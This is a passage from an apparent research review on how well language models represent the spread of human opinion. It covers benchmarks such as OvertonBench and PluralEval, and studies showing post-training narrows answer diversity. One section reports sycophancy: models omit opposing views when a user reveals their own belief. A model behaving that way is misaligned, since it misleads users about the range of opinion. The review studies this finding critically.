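The model matches opinion in Mongolia nearly as well as opinion in the United States, but its improvement on a blind guess for Mongolia is closer to its improvement for Myanmar, which is near the bottom of the ranking. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues made the same objection to letter probabilities, so a baseline is still needed when the model states percentages instead.

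Liu and colleagues propose a different solution, which is to mix the two distributions:

mixed distribution = w × letter probabilities + (1 − w) × stated percentages

They choose the weight w to stay close to the stated percentages while usually keeping the most likely letter on top. In the Sunday street example, a weight of 0.2 gives 47 percent "yes", 41 percent "no" and 12 percent "not sure". This puts "yes" on top, as in the letter probabilities, but increases the distance from people's answers from 0.05 to 0.09. Across six models and the three datasets that Meister and colleagues used, mixing raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6 to 95.6 percent and increased the average distance from human opinion from 0.288 to 0.338. With OLMo, Mongolia fell from second place to tenth.

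It is unclear what the mixture describes, since the model neither answers in those proportions nor states them. Liu and colleagues support it by showing that countries' mixed scores usually correlate better than their stated scores with how well models answer questions about everyday life in those countries. That test covers only 11 countries, which do not include Mongolia. Subtracting the even spread's score is a simpler way to interpret the ranking, and it leaves both original distributions unchanged.

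The term "behavior" is also too broad for the letter probabilities, which measure only what a model does when it must reply with one letter. Ahnert and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model's first-token probabilities may not match the answer it gives in open text.

### What each method can establish

Letter probabilities support claims about how a model completes a particular multiple-choice prompt. They are the natural choice for base models, which often can't follow an instruction to state percentages, and for comparing two versions of a model on the same prompt. Researchers should average the probabilities over different orderings of the options. A low score doesn't establish that a model lacks information about public opinion, as GPT-4's results in the study by Meister and colleagues show.

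Repeated sampling directly tests distributional pluralism, which is defined by how often a model gives each answer. It is also the right method for anyone who plans to simulate respondents one at a time. The results apply only to the prompt, temperature and reply format used, so a study of chatbots should sample ordinary written replies in separate conversations. Asking for thirty answers in one reply instead tests whether the model can write a varied list.

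Asking a model to state percentages tests how well it can estimate a group's opinions. SimBench's top score of 40.8 measures this ability, and a model could reach that score while giving every user the same answer. This distinction matters more for post-trained models, because the gap between describing a distribution of opinions and sampling from it tends to widen during post-training. A model's estimate of how many people hold a belief is also separate from its estimate of whether the belief is true.

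A model can give consistent percentages that are inaccurate. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models how likely travellers were to choose each of 300 American airports. Each model's top destinations quickly stabilised over repeated calls, but they differed between models, including between sizes of Llama. The models can't all be right about the same travellers, and only data from real travellers could show which, if any, is.

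Meister and colleagues suggest a simple way around a model's inability to sample, which is to have the model state the distribution and let an ordinary computer program make the random draws. This works where the model's percentages are close to human data. For the Sunday street question, the program would return "yes" 35 percent of the time, "no" 50 percent and "not sure" 15 percent, which is much closer to the city's opinion than the model's own answers are.

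## Studies of which viewpoints written answers cover

Most people who ask a chatbot about gun control or child-rearing get a few paragraphs back, not a multiple-choice letter or a percentage. A written answer can mention several positions, so researchers usually score it by coverage, the share of people's viewpoints that it includes. They need a list of those viewpoints and a way to decide whether an answer includes each one, and both are harder to get than poll results.

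### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, get both from the same people. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are political, on subjects such as tariffs and the death penalty, and 45 concern values and everyday life, such as whether soulmates are real or whether piracy is theft. Eight models from 2024 and 2025 answered every question. The researchers then recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each of them three questions at random. About 60 people therefore dealt with each question. For each one, they did three things:

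1. They wrote a short statement of their own view.
2. They rated each model's answer from 1 to 5 on the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?"
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

A program uses the votes to group people who agreed and disagreed with the same statements, and each group counts as one viewpoint. The program picks the number of groups that separates people most cleanly, which ranged from 3 to 19 on the political questions. The groups seem to reflect real differences in opinion, since people approved of 85 percent of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49 percent of those from other groups.

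An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". Suppose ten people rate an answer about library fines:

| Group | Ratings | Average | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fines | 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Fines for adults only | 4, 4, 3 | 3.7 | No |
| Fines for everyone | 5, 3 | 4.0 | Yes |

The answer covers two of three viewpoints, so its coverage is 0.67. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over the questions. If this model covered one of four viewpoints on a second question, its OvertonScore across the two would be 0.46. A weighted version counts people instead of groups. For the first question it is 0.70, because seven of the ten people belong to a covered group.

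The averages approximate the formal definition used by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which counts a viewpoint as covered if most of the people who hold it feel represented. If a rating of 4 or more counts as feeling represented, two of the three people in the adults-only group feel represented, but only one of the two who would fine everyone does. Coverage would still be 0.67, but the adults-only group would now be covered and the group that would fine everyone would not.

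### What the scores show

Adjusted for question difficulty, the eight models' scores ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.41 for DeepSeek V3. The average was 0.39, or 0.48 on the weighted version. On gun control, the program found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, including the most common one, that laws should be stricter, and the other seven models covered none.

A model whose answers each covered exactly one viewpoint would score 0.17, and all the tested models beat that. A model whose answers covered only the largest group's viewpoint would have a weighted score of 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 did better. The models often failed to satisfy even the people with the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that this is partly noise, because people who share a view can disagree about whether an answer represents it.

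If so, 1.0 is not a realistic target. A realistic one is unknown because no human writer answered the questions for comparison. Coverage is 0.69 if a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covered it. This shows that different models cover different groups' viewpoints, but each group also gets eight chances to pass the cutoff, which raises the total even if the ratings vary at random.

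The ranking of the models is much less certain than the general level of their scores. DeepSeek V3 has the highest unweighted score, but only Gemma's score is clearly different from the average model's; DeepSeek V3's is not statistically distinguishable from it. Lowering the cutoff from 4 to values between 3.6 and 3.9 left the same three models on top but typically reversed the order of about five of the 28 pairs of models.

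DeepSeek V3 ranked first overall in the full study, but o4-mini ranked first in an earlier pilot by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which had 100 people and 30 questions. The pilot's questions were all political, which probably explains the difference. On the full study's political questions, o4-mini again came first, with 0.36, and DeepSeek V3 came last, with 0.22. DeepSeek V3 ranked first overall because three-quarters of the questions were not about politics, and on those it led with 0.49, while o4-mini was second to last with 0.40.

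Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their results with a study in which people judged the slant of models' political answers. Models with higher OvertonScores tended to seem more slanted (the correlation was −0.41). This is plausible, because a bland centrist answer could seem neutral and still leave out most viewpoints. But the comparison has only seven models, so a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

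### Which views get onto the list

In OvertonBench, the participants determine which viewpoints count as reasonable, and every group that the program finds is listed, however small. On gay conversion therapy, for instance, the program found 13 viewpoints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of them, for a coverage of 0.15, but those two groups contained 82 percent of the participants. About 60 people answered, so the other 11 viewpoints must have belonged to about 11 people, or one person each.

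It is unclear whether these views count as reasonable under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, since one person in 60 is not a significant swath of the population and nobody checked the evidence. The unweighted score still gives each of these people the same weight as the majority. Some may hold a rare view that deserves a mention, but others may just have voted erratically on ten statements. The weighted score avoids this problem but gives real minorities little weight. A minimum group size, such as 5 percent of participants, would be a reasonable compromise, although somebody would have to justify the threshold.

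Measured coverage also depends on how finely researchers divide opinion. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares human and model-written book reviews by the topics they mention and by their perspectives, which are combinations of topics within a review. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as a variety of personas, its reviews covered 98 percent of the human topics, but all the models covered far fewer of the perspectives. For example, a model's reviews may mention plot, prose and ending, yet never include one that criticizes the plot and praises the prose. Measuring only topics would therefore make coverage look nearly complete.

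A list of opinions can also miss disputes about facts. Fane and Surdeanu, in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, collected 1,139 claims that the online database Wikidata marks as disputed, where the answer depends on which authorities a person recognises. None of the four models they tested reliably acknowledged the dispute, and having the models reason first did more harm than good. OvertonBench would not detect this because it excludes questions of fact by design.

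### Can a model replace the raters?

New ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them on the 15 political questions. For each participant, Gemini received the person's written statement and their ratings of other models' answers to the same question. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. The average of the person's other seven ratings, used as the prediction, was off by 0.70 points, so most of Gemini's accuracy could come from how generously each person rates answers in general. Because Gemini needs people's ratings of other answers to the same question, this method can help add a new model to an existing study but can't score a new question.

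The headline result is a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's OvertonScores and the human ones, where 1 means an identical order. This sounds much better than the scores look side by side:

| Model | Score from human ratings | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.299 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 0.292 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
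| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.329 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.224 |

The judge ranks Claude first, but people rank it second to last. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.26, or 0.68 when Claude is excluded.

The figure of 0.88 is so much higher because the researchers replaced only one model's human ratings with the judge's predictions at a time. They did this once for each of the eight models, compared each resulting ranking with the original, and averaged the eight correlations. In each comparison, seven of the eight scores were based on the same human ratings in both rankings, so the correlation is usually high however bad the judge is. A judge that put the remaining model at a random place in the ranking would average about 0.84.

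The judge is not yet a good way to rank models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used it to score three newer models, giving Grok 4 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, the lowest score of all. The judge's scores in the table are off by about 0.05 on average and by 0.10 for Claude, so the difference between Grok and GPT-5.1 is too small to be meaningful, and human raters would need to confirm even Gemini's low score. The researchers recommend using the judge only for a first selection and having people rate the finalists. The judge's top four included three of the four models that people rated highest.

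### Splitting a crowd's comments into claims

Viewpoints can also come from online discussions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scoring method called PluralEval and a dataset called WildSCOPE, which contains about 1,200 Reddit threads. The threads come from forums on economics, politics and personal conflicts. In the threads on personal conflicts, people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong.

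One comment often makes several claims. "Fines punish the poor, and nobody returns books faster because of them" makes two, and an answer could include either without the other. PluralEval therefore splits each comment into single claims, groups the claims that express the same opinion, and summarizes each group. The summaries form the list of viewpoints for that thread. PluralEval then asks the model once for a set number of opinions on the subject, such as ten, and a judge model checks which summaries they match. The scores include recall, which is coverage, and precision, which corresponds to validity.

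Mundada and colleagues test something different from OvertonBench, because a model that lists ten opinions when asked may still mention only one in an ordinary reply. A reviewer objected that users normally get a single answer, and the researchers replied that they had in mind someone who deliberately asks what other people might think.

Their most important finding is that coverage falls when the prompt reveals what the user believes, and the models mainly leave out opposing views. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the person they are talking to. Users had asked for the range of opinions, which does not depend on who is asking, so the omissions can't be explained as help with arguing the user's side. The stated belief also affected the models' judgement of what other people think. In one check on the personal-conflict threads, GPT-4.1 had to pick which of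 two opinions was more popular by Reddit votes. It was right 77.4 percent of the time without a stated belief and 71.2 percent with one.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) explains how average scores can hide a model's tendency to tell users only what they already believe. Suppose half of a town's residents oppose library fines, half support them, and a model agrees with each resident. Its answers split 50/50 overall, matching the town, but no resident hears the other side. OvertonBench's questions don't mention the user's opinion, so its scores may also overstate the range of viewpoints people read after saying what they think.

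How much a user's stated belief affects a model's answer probably depends on the subject. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tests whether a model agrees with each of two opposite claims when a user makes them in casual conversation. On whether cats or dogs are better, the model agreed with one side 100 percent of the time and the other 95 percent. It agreed with one side 100 percent of the time on the shape of the Earth and 85 percent on vegetarianism, and never agreed with the other side on either subject. A model can therefore fail to represent disagreement by agreeing with everyone or by always taking the same side.

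WildSCOPE's viewpoints come from Reddit users, who are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to present their results as specific to Reddit. Another weakness is the judge, which agreed with human raters on 80 percent of 100 pairs of opinions. The pairs were chosen so that the judge had called half of them matches, and guessing would have produced 50 percent agreement. In most of its errors, the judge matched opinions that were on the same topic but made subtly different points.

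Mundada and colleagues argue that this leniency applies to every model and so doesn't affect comparisons, but that holds only if all the models write in a similar way. A lenient judge gives the most undeserved credit to vague opinions, because a sentence such as "fines affect people differently" is loosely related to almost every view on the subject. A model that writes vaguely would therefore gain more than one that states specific opinions.

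Other work suggests that models have trouble with this kind of reading in general. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from structured debates and Reddit discussions, reports that models overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains and misread concessions. A judge that misreads concessions might count "fines do bring books back, but they are still unfair" as covering the case for fines. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* acknowledges that absolute scores can also change with the scoring model and the cutoff for a match.

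Nobody has yet shown that people would call answers with higher PluralEval scores more pluralistic. When a reviewer raised this, Mundada and colleagues replied that a rater would have to know all the viewpoints in a thread to judge. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking people only about their own view, which is a good reason to treat its human ratings as stronger evidence than PluralEval's scores.

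### Coverage without a list of viewpoints

Yang and colleagues avoid lists altogether, counting a human response as covered if the program described earlier places a model response close enough to it. The rope task was one of three creative tasks, and the five small models fell well short of the second human sample on all of them:

| Task | Coverage by models | Coverage by a second human sample |
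|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.352 | 0.889 |
| Ten words as unrelated as possible | 0.386 | 0.894 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.467 | 0.885 |

The models did worst on human responses that were unlike most of the others. In the best case on the rope task, a model achieved 70 percent of the human sample's coverage overall, but only 41 percent among the most unusual 30 percent of responses. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 seems worthwhile on this task, because it more than doubled average coverage, from 0.208 to 0.495, while the share of model responses close to a human one fell from 0.971 to 0.917. Pooling all the models at both temperatures, which gave ten times as many responses as the human sample, still left coverage 11 to 21 percent below the human level.

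Studies that don't use a list of views must still decide how close two responses have to be to count as the same view. Yang and colleagues set this threshold at the typical distance, in the human data, between a response and its 15th-nearest neighbour. On the rope task, the models had 40 percent of the human sample's coverage at that threshold, 21 percent at a stricter one and 60 percent at a looser one. The models covered less than people at every setting, so that finding is solid, but the size of the gap depends partly on the threshold chosen.

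Closeness is also a better sign of shared content in short texts than in long ones. Human and model judges checked 600 pairs of responses. On the rope task, they called 77 percent of the covered pairs clearly similar, compared with 23 percent of the uncovered ones. For fan fiction, only 32 percent of the covered pairs clearly shared an event, compared with 11 percent of the uncovered ones. Yang and colleagues point out another flaw in the fan fiction comparison. The models wrote complete short stories, but the human texts were excerpts written for a fan site. This difference in format may partly explain why, for example, the models missed many passages with sentence fragments.

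None of the study's tasks required an opinion, although Yang and colleagues suggest free-text survey answers as a next step. Opinions may be harder for this method because it places texts by their general similarity. It could place "libraries should fine late borrowers" and "libraries should not fine late borrowers" close together, and might then credit a model with both views even if the model only ever wrote one of them.

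### Do different models give the same answers?

Asking several chatbots a question provides a range of views only if their answers differ. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) tested 105 models from more than 20 developers with 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each request eight times, in separate conversations.

The answers were very similar. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95 percent of those for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of the total. When asked just to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. The 87 models from major developers agreed with each other slightly more than the full set did, so small models were not responsible for the similarity.

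When models gave a condiment other than ketchup, 91 percent of the answers were "mustard". Asking for something unusual didn't add much variety. In an earlier version of the census, 44 models asked for an unusual fruit gave only 12 different ones, and 44 percent of the answers were "durian". If a user asks several chatbots for an unconventional opinion, most might likewise give the same one, though nobody has tested this.

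Parikh scores each model by surprisal, which is the average of −log₂ p, where p is roughly the share of other models' answers that match the model's own. An answer that matches half of the other models' answers scores 1 bit, and one that matches an eighth scores 3 bits. Claude Opus 4.5 had the most conventional answers, at 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the least conventional, at 5.30. Errors can also raise a model's score, as some of Phi-4's rare answers were wrong, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

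People also agree to some extent on which tree to name, so the census needs a human comparison. For 20 of the categories, Parikh used published records of the first example that came to people's minds. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of models' answers and 36 percent of people's. Only 31 percent of people named "oak" as a tree. Orange was the first fruit named by 14 percent of people and in 3 of 828 model answers. When each model was counted once, by its most frequent answer, 92 percent of those answers had also been given by at least one person. This matches the high validity and low coverage that Yang and colleagues found.

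The comparison is imperfect because the people were American students who, in about 2004, listed as many examples as they could. Their shared background probably made their answers more alike than those of the general public, so the true gap may be larger. The students' answers were more concentrated than the models' in two categories, occupations and countries. The difference for occupations was only about a percentage point, but 66 percent of the students named the United States as a country, while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

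The census result about trees doesn't show that models agree on matters of opinion such as gun control. The OvertonBench results suggest that models differ at least somewhat in what they cover, since pooling eight models raised coverage from 0.39 to 0.69. Some of that rise is noise, as explained above, and models with the same opinions could still mention different arguments. The two studies are compatible if models share a default answer but vary in what they add to it, in which case asking a second chatbot would add little when there is room for only one answer.

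### Longer answers

A longer answer has room for more viewpoints, so a coverage score may partly measure length. Lake and colleagues' chat model presented both sides far more often than its base version, but it also wrote about eleven times as much. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effect of length to future work. OvertonBench also has no equivalent of the validity measure, so its score does not penalize a model for adding views that nobody holds. Even a validity measure would not penalize padding around real views.

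Length can distort other measures as well. In a trial run for the census, Parikh used a program to measure how much the models' free-form answers differed. Ernie 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, was the clearest outlier, but inspection showed that this was because of its wordiness and formatting. When limited to one word, Ernie was among the more conventional half of models and shared every answer with at least one other model.

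The simplest remedy is to control the length of answers. PluralEval prompts every model for the same number of opinions, Yang and colleagues kept only stories of 200 to 250 words, and the census allows one word. However, a limit changes the task and sometimes the answer. Models mostly answer "Picasso" when asked for a painter in one word, but without the limit their answers tend to start with Vincent van Gogh. The most common answers for trees, flowers and colours were the same with and without the limit.

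Longer answers may not score better on OvertonBench. A person might give a 3 to an answer that covers their view in one sentence in a list of ten, and a 5 to a short answer that argues the same view well. New human ratings of the same models' answers to the same questions, at 100 words and at 400, would show whether length helps.

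## Models compared before and after preference training

A chatbot that always gives the same answer may never have learned how opinion divides, or it may have learned this in pretraining and stopped showing it later. To find out which, researchers give the same questions to a post-trained model and the base model it was built from. Most of these comparisons cover post-training as a whole, but a few test the model after each stage. The stages are usually instruction tuning (training on example requests with good responses), then preference training, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

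### How much of the match comes from spread alone

On OpinionQA, models trained on human feedback had been further from American opinion than base models. Sorensen and colleagues tested six more pairs of models on 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and 120 statements from a personality test. They measured each model's responses by the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. Each prompt began with three answered questions to show the base models the format, and they averaged the results over five prompts with randomly chosen example answers.

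These are the results for American opinion, with the base model's figure first in each cell. The distances are Jensen–Shannon distances:

| Base model → post-trained version | Entropy | Distance from Americans | Distance after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | 1.38 → 1.15 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | 1.38 → 0.67 | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | 1.20 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
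| Llama 2 13B → Chat | 1.19 → 0.51 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B → IT | 1.40 → 0.81 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.45 → 0.61 |
| GPT-3 → GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.24 → 0.76 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.59 |

Americans' answers had an average entropy of 0.99. All the base models spread their answers more evenly than that, and all the post-trained models except Alpaca spread them less evenly. In every pair, the post-trained version was further from American opinion than the base version. The personality test gave similar results except for GPT-3, where the post-trained version was closer to people. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about that pair because they could not confirm that OpenAI had built one model from the other.

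The last column is a control in which the researchers shuffled each model's probabilities among the options. They did this because a model could be close to public opinion just by spreading its answers about as much as people do, even if it favours different answers. If a model gives "yes" 0.7, "no" 0.2 and "not sure" 0.1, shuffling might give "yes" 0.1, "no" 0.7 and "not sure" 0.2. This keeps the entropy the same but removes the information about which answers are popular.

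Shuffling moved every model further from Americans' answers, so all of them had some of that information. But the gap between base and post-trained models stayed about the same. For Llama 2 13B, it was 0.16 before and after shuffling. The post-trained models therefore seem to do worse because they concentrate too much probability on too few answers, not because they favour less popular ones.

The table also suggests that instruction tuning can cause a large drop in entropy without preference training. Sorensen and colleagues list Alpaca and Tulu as instruction-tuned only, yet Tulu's entropy is about half that of LLaMA.

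### Where post-training helps and where it hurts

Hu and colleagues examined whether the effect of post-training depends on how much people disagree. They grouped SimBench's questions by the entropy of the human answers, on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (an even split). For each group, they calculated how much the score changed between the base model and the post-trained one in 13 pairs of models.

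Where people largely agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8 (a split of about 76 to 24 on a yes-or-no question) and became a loss above that. The correlation between the entropy of people's answers and the benefit was −0.94, but this comes from a plot of group averages, which doesn't show how much individual questions vary.

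Averaged over all questions, post-training raised the score by 4.72 points. Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to separate a helpful effect from a harmful one. It consists of two regressions, both of which control for the human entropy, the dataset and the model family:

1. The first estimates how much post-training changes the entropy of a model's predictions. It lowers it by 0.11.
2. The second estimates how the score depends on post-training and on the model's entropy at the same time. With post-training held constant, a rise of 1 in entropy goes with a score 15.60 points higher. With entropy held constant, post-training goes with a score 6.46 points higher.

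Narrower predictions lower the score by 1.74 points, the product of −0.11 and 15.60 before those two values are rounded. Everything else that post-training changes raises the score by 6.46 points, for an overall gain of 4.72. Hu and colleagues attribute the 6.46-point benefit mainly to better instruction following.

This is a useful way to think about the problem, but the numbers are weak evidence of cause and effect. The second regression assumes that extra entropy helps equally on all questions, which is unlikely, since a flatter prediction should help where people are divided and hurt where they agree. Hu and colleagues also used letter probabilities for base models but stated percentages for post-trained ones. Stated percentages suit post-trained models better, but the switch means that the "everything else" includes the change in elicitation method as well as the effect of training.

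The loss on divided questions has another possible explanation. Because SimBench scores each error against the even spread's average error over the whole dataset, an even spread does well on any question where people happen to be evenly divided. Suppose a dataset has two yes-or-no questions, and people split 50/50 on one and 90/10 on the other:

| | People split 50/50 | People split 90/10 | Average |
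|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always predicts 50/50 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Model that predicts 60/40 and 85/15 | 50 | 75 | 62.5 |

The second model's predictions contain far more information about these people, but replacing the first model with it looks harmful on the divided question. Many base models in SimBench scored little better than an even spread overall (Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2, for example), so some of their advantage on divided questions may likewise not reflect better information about people. The comparison would be more convincing if it also included the score of an even spread at each level of disagreement.

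Further training doesn't always produce the same pattern. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.5, while the ordinary post-trained version scored 16.6. Like a base model, Centaur did better the more people disagreed.

### Following the narrowing through the stages

Jang and colleagues avoided the change of method by having every model give one answer at a time. They told models the probabilities to use, made 200 separate calls for each task and measured the total variation distance between the answers and the target distribution. The five tasks were a random number from 1 to 5, a fair coin flip, a 70/30 choice and two uneven distributions over five options.

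The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 between the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The post-trained Qwen had a distance of 0.80 on the numbers and 0.50 on the coin, the distances that result from giving the same answer every time. However, Llama's post-trained version was much better than its base version at the 70/30 choice, with a distance of 0.02 instead of 0.15. The base models weren't good samplers either, and all three did badly on the uneven five-option tasks.

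Mistral's public description mentions instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the model's result is further evidence that narrowing can occur without it. But additional training alone does not necessarily cause narrowing. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model as the post-trained Qwen and received trillions more tokens of ordinary pretraining, but its distance was only 0.17.

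Jang and colleagues also varied the amount of instruction tuning directly. They subtracted the weights of the base model (the numbers it learns in training) from those of its instruction-tuned version, then added different amounts of this difference to the base model. For OLMo 2, an open model family, the distance was 0.236 with none of the difference added, 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 125 percent. The prompt stayed the same, so the change in weights must have caused the increase.

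The OLMo developers release a copy of the model after every stage, so researchers can see where the narrowing happens. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this for written answers with the newer Olmo 3 7B. They drew 16 responses to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, stories, mathematics and contested topics, and used a program to measure how much the responses differed in meaning. They compared the Think version of the model, which learned from step-by-step reasoning written by two other models, with the Instruct version, which learned from a broader mix of sources.

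| Stage completed | OLMo 2: distance from target | Olmo 3 Think: variety left | Olmo 3 Instruct: variety left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction tuning | 0.321 | 38% | 62% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.411 | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 0.442 | 38% | 34% |

In OLMo 2, instruction tuning and preference training reduced variety by about the same amount. In Olmo 3, instruction tuning caused most of the loss, but how much it removed depended on the data. Preference training removed 23 points of variety from Instruct and only 4 from Think, which had little variety left by that stage. Developers apply the stages in sequence, so these figures show where variety disappeared, not what preference training alone would do to a base model.

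Instruction tuning can restore variety. Olmo 3's developers built its Instruct model from the instruction-tuned Think model, and training on broader data recovered a median of 40 percent of the variety Think had lost. Reinforcement learning can leave most variety intact. Versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code kept 93 percent of their variety.

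Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, also found that most of the similarity between a model's responses was present before preference training. They gave 100 open-ended requests to Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models of several sizes and drew 50 responses to each. After instruction tuning, many responses from the same model read like paraphrases of one another. Preference training and reinforcement learning made them only slightly more similar. The test left out the base models, which need different prompts, so it did not measure how much variety instruction tuning had removed.

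Instruction-tuning examples often come from other post-trained models. Think's examples came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and some of Instruct's came from GPT-4. If preference training had narrowed those models' answers, instruction tuning could narrow the new model's answers too. A loss of variety that appears after instruction tuning may therefore have originated in the other models' preference training.

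Another experiment by Fortier and colleagues makes it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. They tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 examples from LIMA, a small dataset drawn largely from online forums, plus 30 metaphors about unrelated topics. When they asked the tuned model for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, it tended to use one particular image for each topic except hope. None of these images appeared in the tuning examples.

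Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When it was the image the model already used most, it appeared in 48 to 92 percent of later answers. An implausible metaphor, such as "time is a sandwich", had almost no effect, and the model's most common answer was still that time is a river. They conclude that instruction tuning amplifies the base model's existing preferences but can't introduce new ones. The second claim is too strong, because the model did start using the sandwich metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. Developers often train on thousands of examples with similar patterns.

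Across the studies, instruction tuning accounts for much of the loss of variety in models' answers, and sometimes most of it. Preference training often narrows the answers further.

### Simulating people and estimating percentages

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emulate or Estimate?* that studies of opinion simulation disagree partly because they test two different abilities. In emulation, a model answers as one person at a time, and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the model directly states what percentage of people would give each answer. Meister and colleagues had already shown that post-trained models do better when they state percentages, and the new study also tests matched base models.

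It used 59 questions about economics from a 2019 Pew survey, each with four possible answers. The models represented the American public as a whole and six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. For emulation, each model wrote 100 free-text answers per question without seeing the options, and a judge model matched each answer to an option. Base models continued an interview transcript, while post-trained models were told to answer as a participant.

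These are the average total variation distances from Pew's results:

| | Emulation: base | Emulation: post-trained | Estimation: base | Estimation: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base model was better at emulation in every pair and for every group. Post-training improved estimation in the two larger pairs and made it very slightly worse in the smallest. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no public base version, had the best estimates, at 0.142.

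An even spread of answers would score 0.271, so the base models did hardly better than a blind guess on this measure. They beat an even spread more clearly on Wasserstein distance, averaging between 0.415 and 0.457, compared with 0.582 for the even spread. Their answers tended to be near the right part of the scale even when they missed the exact option.

The base models also represented the differences between groups better. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured how far apart each pair of groups was, in Pew's data and in the models' answers. The base models made these distances about 30 percent too small, and the post-trained models made them about twice as large as in Pew's data. The base models also showed more accurately which groups were furthest apart. Someone who needs simulated respondents that differ in realistic ways therefore has a reason to prefer a base model, but someone who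 only needs the percentages would do better with a large post-trained model.

The two kinds of model received different prompts, which is a possible weakness. When representing the public as a whole, the post-trained models also received an odd instruction to reflect the full range of American opinion but return only one participant's answer. A better prompt might have helped them, although the researchers had already raised the temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. Jang and colleagues also tried eight ways of asking GPT-4o for one answer at a time, including step-by-step reasoning, and none reduced the average distance from the target below 0.43.

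GPT-4o could describe the same targets almost perfectly, with an average distance of 0.03, but the prompt had just stated them. The OpinionQA test is better evidence, because GPT-4o had to estimate the percentages itself and still did much better than by simulating people. Jang and colleagues found that simulation did not fail mainly on questions where the model lacked knowledge of public opinion. The errors of the two methods were essentially uncorrelated, and on the 25 questions where the estimated percentages were worst, simulation was still less accurate (0.494 against 0.339).

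SimBench's results for OLMo 2 suggest that preference training itself can improve estimation. The score depends on the model's size as well as the stage:

| Stage completed | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2.6 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| Instruction tuning | −11.4 | −20.5 | 11.3 |
| Preference training (DPO) | −19.6 | 9.4 | 19.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | −21.4 | 9.6 | 18.3 |

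The drop after pretraining is hard to interpret because the elicitation method also changes at that point. The later rows are comparable because they all use stated percentages. Preference training raised the score by 30 points for the 13B model and 8.5 points for the 32B model, but lowered it by 8 points for the 7B model. The same stage may therefore make a model worse at giving varied answers but better at estimating how people's answers vary. The evidence is limited to one model family, but the smallest model's weak results match those of Grief-Albert and colleagues.

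### Whether anything valuable is lost

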